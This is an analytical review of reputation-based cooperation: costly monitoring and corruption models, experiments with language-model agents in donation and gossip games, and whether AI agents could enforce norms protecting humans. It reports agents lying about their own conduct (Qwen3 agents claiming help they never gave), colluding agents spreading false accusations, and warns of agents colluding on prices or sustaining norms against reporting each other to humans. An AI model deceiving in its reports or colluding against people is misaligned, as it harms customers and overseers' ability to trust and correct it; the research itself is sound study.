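The people who punished earned less than half as much as those who helped selectively and left punishment to others. This is the second-order free-rider problem, and the theory predicts it if observers give no credit for punishing. Other experiments suggest that they don't. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* notes that offenders seldom treat their punisher better afterwards, so a better reputation is the likelier reward. But the Max Planck Society's *Punishment of egoistic behaviour is not rewarded* reports that observers looking for cooperative partners rarely picked people who had punished selfishness, and that punishers preferred to hide what they had done. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* found that punishing a partner also drives that partner away. A group that needs punishment therefore can't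 count on people to credit punishers on their own, so its assessment rule has to do so explicitly.

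## Paying for observation and record-keeping

Every sanction described so far depends on someone watching donors, judging what they did and passing on the judgment. Most models assume this work takes no time or money. If it does, each agent does best by using the record and leaving its upkeep to others, so the second-order free-rider problem returns in the provision of information.

### Why reporting doesn't pay the reporter

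Suzuki and Kimura (2013), in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, showed that even a small reporting cost is enough to undermine indirect reciprocity. In their model, an observer sees each encounter and decides whether to pay for a report that updates the donor's standing. An agent's payoff is what it earns in the donation game minus what it spends on reports. Its earnings depend on how it treats others and on its own standing, and its reports affect neither. An agent that stops reporting therefore earns as much as before and saves the whole cost. This is true under any assessment rule, for any positive reporting cost and any benefit from help. Once nobody reports, standing no longer reflects conduct, and helping no longer benefits the helper.

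Their simulations of 200 agents gave the same result. When reporting did not reduce an agent's payoff, cooperation evolved more easily the less helpers gave up and the more often agents met. When reporting reduced the payoff by just 1 per cent of the benefit of help, cooperation could not evolve under image scoring, simple standing or stern judging. It also could not evolve when the recipient, rather than a bystander, had to file the report.

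One remedy is to lower the standing of observers who stay silent. Suzuki and Kimura added a second observer to watch the first and impose this penalty. Cooperation still failed unless the second observer's task cost nothing, because agents skipped that task too.

People don't follow their own interest this strictly. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) cites an experiment in which participants tended to share helpful information even when they gained nothing by it. It also describes a model in which sellers can see whether a buyer files reports, and give better treatment to buyers who do because they fear a bad rating. Reporting then benefits the reporter, which Suzuki and Kimura's model rules out. However, in the experiment in *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, participants shared information less often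 when they had to pay to pass it on, and when they were competing with one another.

### Making payment a condition of good standing

In *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) replaced individual reports with a single system that judges every donor and shares the results. Each agent that supports the system pays k per round. Agents that use the record without paying help the same recipients as payers and receive the same help, so they always earn exactly k more. As a result, payers die out and the record is no longer kept.

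The solution is to charge a fee in advance, as pooled punishment funds do, by adding a payment stage to the start of each round. The system records who has paid, and donors help only recipients who have paid and behaved well. Refusing to help a non-payer counts as justified.

To see when this is stable, suppose that everyone pays and uses simple standing or stern judging. Let g be the share of agents in good standing, and e again the probability that intended help fails. A donor meets a good recipient with probability g and stays good if the help succeeds. With probability 1 − g it meets a bad recipient, refuses, and stays good. Therefore

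g = (1 − e)g + (1 − g), which gives g = 1/(1 + e).

With one turn in each role per round, an agent receives b with probability (1 − e)g and gives up c with the same probability. After the fee, it is left with (1 − e)(b − c)/(1 + e) − k. A lone agent that neither pays nor helps gets no help and spends nothing, so it earns 0. Payers can keep such agents out if

(1 − e)(b − c)/(1 + e) > k,

which is the condition that Sasaki and colleagues give. They illustrate it with b = 1.5, c = 1, e = 0.01 and k = 0.3. The left side is then 0.99 × 0.5 / 1.01, or 0.49, so the system is stable and each payer keeps 0.19 per round.

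The table shows what payers earn at these values under simple standing, and what a lone agent of each other type would earn among them:

| | Non-payment has no effect on standing | Non-payment brings bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| Pays and helps good recipients | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Doesn't pay, helps good recipients | 0.49 | −0.98 |
| Doesn't pay, helps everyone | 0.48 | −0.99 |
| Doesn't pay, never helps | 0.01 | 0 |

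In the right-hand column, non-payers who keep helping lose nearly 1 per round, because nobody helps them in return. An agent that stops paying does best to stop helping too, so the condition compares payers with agents that neither pay nor help. Sasaki and colleagues point out that the fee works like the contribution in the shunning model. Their model faces the same threat, from payers who keep helping non-payers.

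With these values, about 61.5 per cent of all possible starting mixtures of the four strategies lead to full payment. In the rest, payers disappear and nobody helps anyone. If all other agents never pay or help, payers have to start with about 61 per cent of the population (the two figures are similar only by coincidence). They need far fewer if many non-payers already consult the record, because these agents help payers and refuse each other. According to the model's equations, even a lone payer does better than the others once such agents make up about a fifth of a population in which nobody else helps. The equations assume that the record works no matter how few agents fund it, which makes the early stages look easier than they would be.

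The main model also assumes that the system makes no mistakes about who has paid. Sasaki and colleagues relax this assumption in a supplement. By their formula, with the values above, payers keep their advantage until about 23 per cent of payment labels are wrong. More importantly, the model assumes that checking payments costs nothing beyond k and that whoever does it is honest. Suzuki and Kimura's remedy worked only when watching the observers cost nothing. A payment stage comes close to meeting that condition, since an account that receives the fees already lists who has paid.

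### A tax-funded body of judgement

The public body that Kessinger and Plotkin propose would pay for its verdicts with a compulsory tax. Everyone would pay the same amount each round, and the body's members would split the revenue as salary.

The highest tax that people would rationally accept is the difference between what they earn with the body and what they would earn without it. Under stern judging with private opinions, cooperation collapses and everyone earns 0. For a body with one member who assigns the wrong label with probability μ, the maximum is therefore

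(b − c)(1 − μ).

With b = 2, c = 1 and one label in ten wrong, this comes to 0.9 per round. People who already partly agree about reputations have less to gain. For example, suppose the members of two equal-sized groups agree within each group for free, and deal with outsiders as often as with each other. Kessinger and Plotkin's equations imply that they earn 0.7 per round without a common body, so they would pay at most 0.2 for one.

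This calculation shows when a population gains from the tax as a whole, but each person would still prefer that only the others paid. The body therefore checks taxpayers and gives bad standing to any evader it catches. Let t be the tax as a fraction of the maximum and δ the probability of catching an evader in a given round. Evaders who otherwise follow the rule cannot spread if

δ > t.

Evaders cannot spread under a tax of 0.3, one third of the maximum, if the body catches them more than a third of the time. The tax must also be low enough to keep out evaders who refuse to help anyone. If one label in ten is wrong and nobody checks payments, they can spread at a tax of 80 per cent of the maximum, however valuable help is.

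The body's members might also sell good standing. In the model, a member whom an audit catches taking bribes loses the job and the salary. The smallest bribe worth accepting is therefore the probability of getting caught times the salary. Suppose 1,000 people pay 0.3 each to a body with one member, who earns 300 per round. If the probability of getting caught is 1 in 100 per round, a bribe has to be at least 3, which is more than the 2 that good standing can bring in. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, a bribe of 0.3 is enough. Someone who pays that bribe and never helps anyone nets 1.7, compared with 0.6 for an honest taxpayer.

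At this tax rate, the probability has to be at least about 1 in 214 to make bribery unprofitable. Halving the tax would raise that minimum to 1 in 120, because a member with a lower salary has less to lose. But a higher tax does not always help, because some evaders offer a bribe only after the body has caught them, and they rarely pay one if checks are infrequent. Raising the tax then hurts honest taxpayers more than these evaders.

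The calculation covers only a single briber, and bribes may get cheaper as they become more common. A member who takes one bribe already risks losing the salary, so a second bribe adds no risk unless it makes detection more likely.

### Who checks the record-keeper?

The regress ends among users of the record, because turning away a non-payer saves a donor the cost of helping. But somebody still has to run the payment check and audit the body, so the regress moves from the whole population to those people. In Kessinger and Plotkin's model, audits happen with a fixed probability, cost nothing and involve no auditor who could take a bribe. Kessinger and Plotkin also leave open how a population would set up such a body.

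The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *New Study Reveals the Social Leverage Effect* describes how people design institutions around behaviour that reputation can reliably reward, for example by appointing monitors. Watching one official takes less work than watching 1,000 taxpayers. If an audit cost 100 and took place every 200 rounds, it would add only 0.0005 per round to each person's tax.

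Individuals may stop making even inexpensive checks if they have to pay for them themselves. Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019) modelled this in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, using umpires who charge a fee to oversee donation games. Honest umpires fine players who refuse to help, while corrupt ones take a bribe instead. Before playing, each player can pay to find out whether the umpire is honest, and can refuse to play if they don't like the answer.

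In the main example, when everyone else cooperates and all umpires are honest, a cooperator earns 0.2 per game if they check the umpire and 0.3 if they don't. Checking therefore dies out, corrupt umpires spread, and cooperation collapses. Checking then becomes worthwhile again because it lets cooperators avoid corrupt umpires, who lose customers, and honesty becomes profitable again. In simulations with 50 players and 10 umpires, this cycle kept repeating, and honest umpires outnumbered corrupt ones by about two to one on average. With larger populations and more random experimentation, corruption settled at a steady level above zero.

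These umpires impose fines rather than assign standing, but users who must pay to verify a reputation ledger have the same reason to stop checking once they trust it. Lee and colleagues conclude that checking an institution has to be affordable. A tax can pay for audits even when nobody suspects anything, provided the body being audited doesn't control the money.

Competition could discipline record-keepers without anyone inspecting them. In Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, two monitors sell donors information about standings. A monitor can save money by watching fewer encounters and inventing the missing entries at random. Clients never verify the entries. They compare how well each monitor's clients do and show which monitor they prefer, and the less popular monitor then copies its rival. Under image scoring, monitoring always died out. Under simple standing and stern judging, competition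 led to regular monitoring and stable cooperation, even when the monitors started out watching nothing. This outcome required enough donors who based their help on standing, and these donors had to respond to differences between monitors faster than they changed their own strategy.

Two monitors also keep two records, which can disagree about whether a refusal was justified. Under stern judging, the monitors had to watch almost every encounter, and cooperation still reached only a moderate level. Simple standing produced more cooperation with less monitoring. But when a monitor that used stern judging competed with one that used simple standing, the stern one always won, because its clients received more help from the other monitor's clients than they gave in return. Clients who choose the monitor that serves them best can therefore reduce cooperation across the whole population. Nakamura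 and Dieckmann allowed for lazy monitors but not for monitors that sell good ratings.

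## Testing whether AI agents cooperate through reputation

The evidence so far comes from equations, simulations and human volunteers. In a simulation, the modeller writes every agent's strategy in advance. An agent built on a large language model works without a prewritten strategy: it reads a description of the game and a record of what others have done, then writes its move. Researchers have put such agents into donation games to see whether they help those who have helped others, and whether free riders lose out.

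### The first experiments

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each population had 12 agents running on the same model. Each agent started with 10 units and played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient and never meeting the same partner twice. A donor could give away any share of its units, and the recipient received double that amount. Before deciding, the donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After each game, the six richest agents stayed, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

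Only the Claude populations grew richer on average over the generations, and only in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of its holdings on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot start below some threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are weak evidence for this. All five GPT-4o populations declined, and several Gemini populations improved for a while and then crashed.

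The gap between Claude and Gemini populations widened when donors could also pay to take away twice as much from the recipient. Claude populations did somewhat better with this costly punishment available, although they used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer.

Vallinder and Hughes report that Claude agents developed increasingly intricate ways of punishing free riders, partly by looking at how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. The late Claude strategy they print as an example uses this information backwards, giving less to recipients whose partners had been stingy. Apart from small adjustments, the donor gives 19 per cent of its holdings, plus 76 per cent of the share the recipient last gave, 19 per cent of the share that recipient's partner had given before, and 5 per cent of the share given before that. Suppose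 the recipient gave 30 per cent and the oldest gift in the chain was 50 per cent. If the partner had earlier given 80 per cent, the recipient now gets about 60 per cent of the donor's holdings. If the partner had given only 10 per cent, the recipient gets about 46 per cent. An agent is therefore punished more for giving little to a miser than for giving little to a generous partner, whereas a rule with justified refusal would punish only stinginess towards the generous partner.

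Later authors found other weaknesses in the design. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that it cannot rule out a bias in how new agents rewrite the advice they receive. If Claude tends to make any strategy a little more generous, donations will rise even when generosity brings no advantage. Vallinder and Hughes had raised this possibility themselves, since new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that the game had a fixed number of rounds, so self-interested agents had no reason to cooperate. But the agents did not know how many rounds there would be, which weakens this objection.

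In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a system in which agents write short descriptions of one another, attach a score between −1 and 1, pass on gossip, and decide whom to stay in contact with. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game. Cooperation lasted in all three games with RepuNet but collapsed without it. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and shunned those who exploited others. They also preferred to pass on praise, which could make offenders harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues note that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents in the population, so its success does not show that self-interested agents would cooperate.

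### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues designed their own experiment to have no altruists and no central observer. They prompt every agent to maximise its own long-run payoff. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then publishes a message of up to 150 words about the donor in a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone. All messages go into a permanent public log, which later donors read alongside their own memories before they decide.

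In the main game, each of the nine agents met every other agent once, acting as donor four times and recipient four times. Helping reduced the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5.

The theory behind the experiment depends on patience. Let γ be the value an agent places on a payoff one round from now, as a fraction of the same payoff today. If everyone keeps helping, an agent that starts as donor gives up c, receives b a round later, gives up c again, and so on. The discounted total is

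−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor that refuses, and whom everybody refuses from then on, gets 0. Helping is at least as good as refusing if

γ ≥ c/b.

This condition has the same form as q > c/b, with patience (γ) in place of information (q). Here γ must be at least 0.2, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.99. They also prove that never helping remains an equilibrium, so theory alone is not enough to predict which outcome the agents will reach.

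Their proof has the same gap as image scoring. In the proof, donors help everyone whom no recipient has reported for refusing, and permanently refuse everyone else. But if a donor refuses a reported offender, a truthful report of that refusal puts the donor in bad standing too. The donor would do better to help the offender and keep a clean record. Simple standing would close the gap without changing the condition. However, the offender is the only witness to a justified refusal, so it would have to vouch for the agent that turned it away.

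Zhu and colleagues ran the game five times with each of eight models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the share of turns in which donors helped. In the first two columns, agents believed the game would go on indefinitely, while in the last column they knew when it would end.

| Model | Type, according to Zhu and colleagues | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
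| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, and the four reasoning models went from never helping to helping between 69 and 100 per cent of the time. When the game had a known end, the same four almost entirely stopped helping, as theory predicts, but GPT-4o Mini continued. Nobody gains a useful reputation in the last round, so self-interested donors refuse to help, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start.

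Changing γ gives a sharper test. At 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, DeepSeek in thinking mode never helped and o4-mini helped 1 per cent of the time. At 0.5, above the threshold, DeepSeek helped 80 per cent of the time and o4-mini 97 per cent. These two models behave much like the agents in the theory. Kimi-K2 does not, since it still helped about half the time at 0.1, and neither does GPT-4o Mini, which helped in every turn.

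Gossip, in the form of buyers' reviews, also raised the quality of goods in a market with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers could save money by supplying poor goods. With DeepSeek in thinking mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent. With GPT-4o Mini, the share rose only from 0 to 13 per cent, and the agents were no better off.

The prompts made this easier. They told donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message about them, which might affect how others treated them later. They also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Removing that explanation made no difference to the best models. The experiment does not show whether agents would think of their reputation without being reminded of it.

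### Liars and simpler signals

Zhu and colleagues then tried to break the system. They first added an agent that always refused to help and never posted messages. The other agents helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated.

A harder test used two colluding agents that refused to help anyone, praised each other in public and posted false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two liars. The ordinary agents compared the public messages with their own experience, gave less weight to accusations that did not match it, and stopped helping the pair. This was fairly easy because the liars refused every time, which gave each partner first-hand evidence against them. A pair that helped most partners and lied only about a chosen victim would leave far less evidence.

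Agents also made false reports when there were no attackers. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused, and a Qwen3 agent harshly condemned one that had helped. Most populations coped with such errors.

In another version, donors could post their own account of what they had done, next to the recipient's. The last column below shows cooperation in that version. The two middle columns show games in which recipients could send only a 1 or a 0 instead of a written message, either with an agreed meaning (1 for approval, 0 for a warning) or without one.

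| Model | Written gossip | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning | Written gossip plus donors' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% |
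| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% |

Letting agents describe their own conduct ruined cooperation among Llama, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 agents. Qwen3 donors never helped, yet in 64 per cent of their reports they said they had. One reasoned that its best choice in the first round was to refuse and lie about it, because it had no track record to contradict the lie. DeepSeek in thinking mode always helped and always told the truth.

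Zhu and colleagues conclude that a binary signal cannot replace written gossip, but their figures clearly support this only when agents have not agreed what the signal means. Without that agreement, o4-mini fell from 98 to 20 per cent. With it, four of the eight models do at least as well with the signal as with written messages. The other four do worse, but with five runs per model, none of those differences is much larger than its standard error. This is good news for a reputation ledger that stores only good or bad standing, provided its operator publishes what the labels mean.

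### Do better reasoners free ride?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. Zhu and colleagues present their result as a correction, arguing that such models respond to incentives and cooperate when a reputation makes it worthwhile. The two findings are compatible, since the reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment never helped anyone without gossip either. The experiment also shows that the same models change their behavior when the payoffs change.

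That is encouraging for designers who can control the payoffs, but less so for anyone hoping that models will cooperate out of habit. A model that helps only when helping raises its own payoff will stop when it predicts that the game is about to end or that nobody will find out.

Results from newer models are less favourable to reputation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025, together with GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. In single encounters, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. This included Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off, so free riding is no longer limited to reasoning models.

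Tewolde and colleagues then compared several ways of making cooperation pay. The figures show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Single encounters | 7% |
| Reputation: partner's record and the records of its earlier partners | 23% |
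| Reputation: partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with binding payments | 80% |

In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation in the games tested, although reputation based only on the partner's own record does so under a weaker notion of equilibrium. In practice, reputation produced the least cooperation by a wide margin. Cooperation seemed to fall further when agents also had information about earlier partners, which they need to recognise a justified refusal, but the difference between the two versions of reputation is within the margin of error.

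In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation through reputation tended to rise when the game was likely to end sooner. Patience should have the opposite effect, which is what Zhu and colleagues found. Models were also less willing to cooperate with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Only first-round partners lack a record, so this difference may only reflect a decline in cooperation after the first round. Of the models' explanations for their decisions, 58 per cent mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions, and none mentioned reciprocity.

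Several differences could explain why reputation worked so much better for Zhu and colleagues than in *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues. In Zhu's study, recipients gained five times what donors gave up, compared with twice in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, and agents expected a longer future. Zhu's agents also read written judgements, while those in *CoopEval* saw only what others had done in the last three rounds. Finally, *CoopEval* mixed six models in one population, so a cautious model could discourage the others from cooperating. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most. *CoopEval*'s less favourable result is more relevant to a ledger for real agents, which would have to serve a mixed population.

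Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens when users gradually switch to whichever model earns most. Repeated play, mediators and contracts then achieved at least 99 per cent of the possible gain. They could not run this analysis for reputation, so its weak result comes from a population that had no chance to adapt. Unlike reputation, contracts and mediators need somebody to enforce payments or act on the agents' behalf.

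### Models as judges

A ledger needs judgements as well as decisions, and an operator might use a language model to make those judgements. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of players in their three-player public goods game, 50 times for each situation. They called the two actions X and Y so that words like "defect" would not hint at the answer.

Given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, whoever the co-players were. Wei and colleagues then added background to the prompts. One prompt summarised what the leading eight rules have in common, and another explained that the aim was a norm that sustains cooperation and resists free riding. Both made the models more punitive, in that they more readily approved of members who held back, especially when both co-players had bad reputations.

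When exactly one co-player was bad, the models approved of refusing to cooperate in only a minority of cases, although refusing in that case keeps rare free riders from spreading. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation in the long run. An operator can avoid this problem by using a model only to establish what an agent did, and a fixed assessment rule to assign the agent's new reputation.

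### Agents that learn by trial and error

Language models are trained on a lot of text about reputation before they play. Reinforcement learning agents start without that knowledge and adjust their behaviour based on the rewards they have received. They have a hard time learning about reputation because the loss from refusing to cooperate comes long after the refusal, once an observer has reported it and later partners have acted on the report.

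Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed a single learner in a population that already followed simple standing or stern judging. With standard learning methods, the learner ended up treating everyone alike, for example by always or never helping. With the paper's new method, the learner uses only public observations to model how the others judge and act, then uses that model to trace how each of its actions affects its own later reward. This learner came to treat recipients with good and bad reputations differently, and reached 99 per cent of what full cooperation would yield. An agent can therefore learn a community's existing rule from public observations. But because the rest of the population was fixed, the result does not show that a group of learners would arrive at such a rule together.

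Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied how the distance gossip travels affects cooperation. Learning agents formed opinions of those they could see and averaged them with the opinions of others within a set distance, which ranged from zero to far enough to include the whole population. That distance affected cooperation both in a prisoner's dilemma with changing groups and in Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples that stop growing back if they take too many. In Harvest, spreading reputations led to higher rewards, less aggression and more sustainable picking. But agents were directly rewarded for having a good reputation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the help that a good reputation brings would have been enough to make them cooperate.

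### What simulated games leave untested

These results don't settle whether AI agents would enforce a norm by justified refusal. Agents could cooperate at high rates under image scoring, where shunning an offender harms the agent that does it. *SODE* (2026) describes a test that separately measures whether an agent treats partners with good and bad reputations differently and whether it behaves better when others can see it. Earlier work had conflated the two. Settling the question would also require measuring how agents treat a donor that has just refused to help a known offender.

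In the gossip experiments of Zhu and colleagues, reporting was free and every recipient had to post a message. Suzuki and Kimura showed that even a tiny reporting cost destroys cooperation among self-interested agents, and agents that calculate as closely as o4-mini seem likely to stop reporting once it reduces their payoff. It is also unclear whether the results would hold in larger groups, because the donation games involved only 9 to 12 agents, and in the gossip experiments each agent could read the entire public log before every decision. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner, which would work for a larger population but would make it harder to notice that two accusers always act together.

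The games also make conduct much easier to judge, because help is a number whose value everyone knows, and the recipient always sees whether it arrived. Outside the games, an agent that buys an analysis or software may not discover for weeks that the work was poor. Deployed agents also act on instructions from different owners, which may conflict with keeping a good reputation, while the experiments gave all agents the same goal.

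Finally, only the agents can gain or lose in these games, so a population could score 100 per cent in every table above and still harm people outside it. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents that have learned to cooperate might also collude, for instance by fixing prices at their customers' expense, and Tewolde and colleagues give the same warning.

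## Making the protection of humans a condition of good standing

Agents can withhold help over any kind of misconduct, including misconduct towards outsiders. Under a protection norm, an agent that harms humans, or fails to protect them as required, loses good standing, and the other agents stop helping it. If the shunning model describes AI agents well enough, they would enforce this norm on one another without any reward from humans. Panchanathan and Boyd never considered this case, so applying their model to AI agents is an inference, as are the worked examples in this section. Several features of real dealings between agents count against applying the model this way.

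### A duty owed to outsiders

Let C be what an agent gives up by protecting humans, such as the profit from a job that would hurt people or the time spent checking that its work is safe. Mutual aid is whatever agents do for each other, such as sharing data or lending spare computing time. The model also requires successful strategies to spread. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this to happen among AI agents because companies with weaker designs will copy stronger ones.

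The stability condition compares C with the value of mutual aid. It does not contain B, the benefit that contributions produce, so all of B can go to humans. In the earlier example, C was 5, B was 10 and mutual aid was worth 17.9 to each member over 20 periods. The payoffs are then:

| | Members receive the benefit | Humans receive the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Shunner | 10 − 5 + 17.9 = 22.9 | 0 − 5 + 17.9 = 12.9 |
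| Lone violator | 10 | 0 |
| Shunner's lead | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Each member, if all drop the norm but keep mutual aid | 17.9 | 17.9 |

A Shunner is 12.9 ahead of a lone violator in both columns. Agents would protect humans so that other agents keep helping them, and would accept any duty that lowers their payoff by less than 17.9. This works even if humans never repay them, as long as the agents need each other, because an agent that can do everything for itself loses nothing when others refuse to help it.

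By the same calculation, norms that hurt people can also be stable. Suppose agents withheld help from any agent that refused to take part in defrauding humans. If taking part cost 5, this norm would be exactly as stable as the protection norm. If the fraud made money, C would be negative and the norm would be even easier to sustain. A norm against reporting other agents to humans would also be easy to sustain, since keeping quiet takes no effort.

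Harmful norms can appear without anyone designing them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines a social welfare scenario in which interacting AI agents produce implicit social scoring. Whoever writes the assessment rule therefore has to specify the content of a protection norm.

### Adding the norm to an existing ledger

The first ledgers for AI agents will probably record whether agents keep their promises to each other. Agents that use such a ledger resemble the Reciprocators in the shunning model, who ignore contributions. A lone agent that started refusing partners that had harmed humans would therefore lose the other agents' help.

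Panchanathan and Boyd give an approximate condition for a few Shunners to spread among Reciprocators. As before, r measures how strongly agents with the same strategy tend to end up in the same groups:

r × [B + (2wb − c)/(1 − w)] > C + (wb − c)/(1 − w).

The left side is what a Shunner gains from the contributions and help of other Shunners in its group, and the right side is the lone Shunner's shortfall from before. With the figures above and no mistakes, the condition becomes 66r > 23, so r must exceed about 0.35. If the benefit goes to humans, B disappears from the left side and the condition becomes 56r > 23, so r must exceed about 0.41. These numbers are rough because the formula is accurate only for small r, but losing B always makes it harder for Shunners to spread.

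Without B, shunning also loses the help it could get from competition between groups. Shunners who share the benefit among themselves earn 22.9, more than the 17.9 earned in groups that only practise mutual aid. When humans receive the benefit instead, Shunners earn only 12.9, so imitation favours groups without the norm.

An operator can avoid these problems by writing the norm into the assessment rule from the start, but each agent would gain 5 if everyone moved to a rival ledger without the norm. The operator therefore needs a way to keep agents from leaving. For instance, human customers could refuse to hire agents that are not on its ledger, or a regulator could require agents to be listed there.

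### Refusing a profitable trade

In the donation game, an agent that refuses to help an offender keeps what it would have given. Commercial agents, however, mostly trade, and a trade benefits both sides, so an agent that refuses to trade with a violator loses its own share of the profit.

Suppose a trade earns each side 1 and good standing is worth 2, as in the earlier comparison of assessment rules. The table shows what an agent gains or loses by refusing a partner in bad standing:

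| Assessment rule | Refusing a gift that costs the giver 1 | Refusing a trade that earns each side 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | −1 | −3 |
| Simple standing | +1 | −1 |
| Stern judging | +3 | +1 |

Simple standing is enough for gifts but not for trades. An agent that protects humans but keeps trading with violators stays in good standing and earns 1 more than an agent that joins the boycott, so second-order free riding returns. Stern judging prevents this because anyone who trades with a violator loses good standing.

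Even under stern judging, the boycott holds only if the profit from trading with a violator is smaller than the value of good standing times the probability that others find out about the trade. If others discover half of these trades, the expected loss is 1, which only cancels the profit. A violator can also offer its partner almost 2 by giving up nearly all of its own share, and then even a small chance of secrecy makes the trade worthwhile for the partner.

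An agent that refuses to trade with a violator loses only the difference between that trade and the next best one. If the violator's trade is worth 1 and another supplier offers one worth 0.9, the refuser loses 0.1. A boycott is therefore easier to sustain against an agent with many competitors than against one that provides something nobody else can.

### The Maghribi traders

In some kinds of trade, merchants can profit from joining a boycott even if no one punishes those who break it. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) describes the best-known example, the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who operated in the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They employed agents overseas who could easily have kept the goods or the money. According to Greif, the merchants formed a coalition whose members shared information about agents and refused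 to employ any agent who had cheated one of them.

In Greif's analysis, merchants had a financial reason not to hire a known cheater, because he had to be paid more than other agents to stay honest. Suppose an agent can pocket goods worth 10. If he has a clean record, he can expect 20 more periods of work with one merchant or another, so a premium of just over 0.5 per period makes honesty more profitable than theft. A known cheater can expect only the 5 periods of his present job, since nobody else will hire him afterwards, so he needs a premium of more than 2 per period. The merchant therefore saves about 1.5 per period by choosing the agent with a clean record, even if he feels no duty to the coalition.

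The coalition had a second rule, which *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* quotes from Greif's earlier work. If a cheater set himself up as a merchant, agents who cheated him would not count as cheaters. This rule extended justified refusal and closed off the cheater's other way of making a living. In the paper's own model, a strategy based on the same principle plays an important role in stable cooperation. It withholds help only from those who refused someone cooperative. AI agents should probably not copy the second rule, because a violator may be working for a human customer who did nothing wrong and who would lose money if other agents were free to cheat the violator.

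Greif's reasoning about wages seems to carry over. An AI agent that has lost its standing for harming humans has little left to lose by cheating its trading partners, so they would have to pay it more or watch it more closely to keep it honest. This gives them a reason to avoid it as long as they expect most others to refuse to deal with it, even if they don't care about the humans it harmed or think the harm reveals a bad character. If everyone expects the boycott to fail, a violator has as much to lose as any other agent, and partners have no reason to avoid it.

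This private reason for a boycott exists only where partners can cheat. If a binding contract releases payment automatically on delivery, a violator is as safe to deal with as any other agent. Agents therefore have less reason to shun those that harm humans as contracts protect agents more completely from each other.

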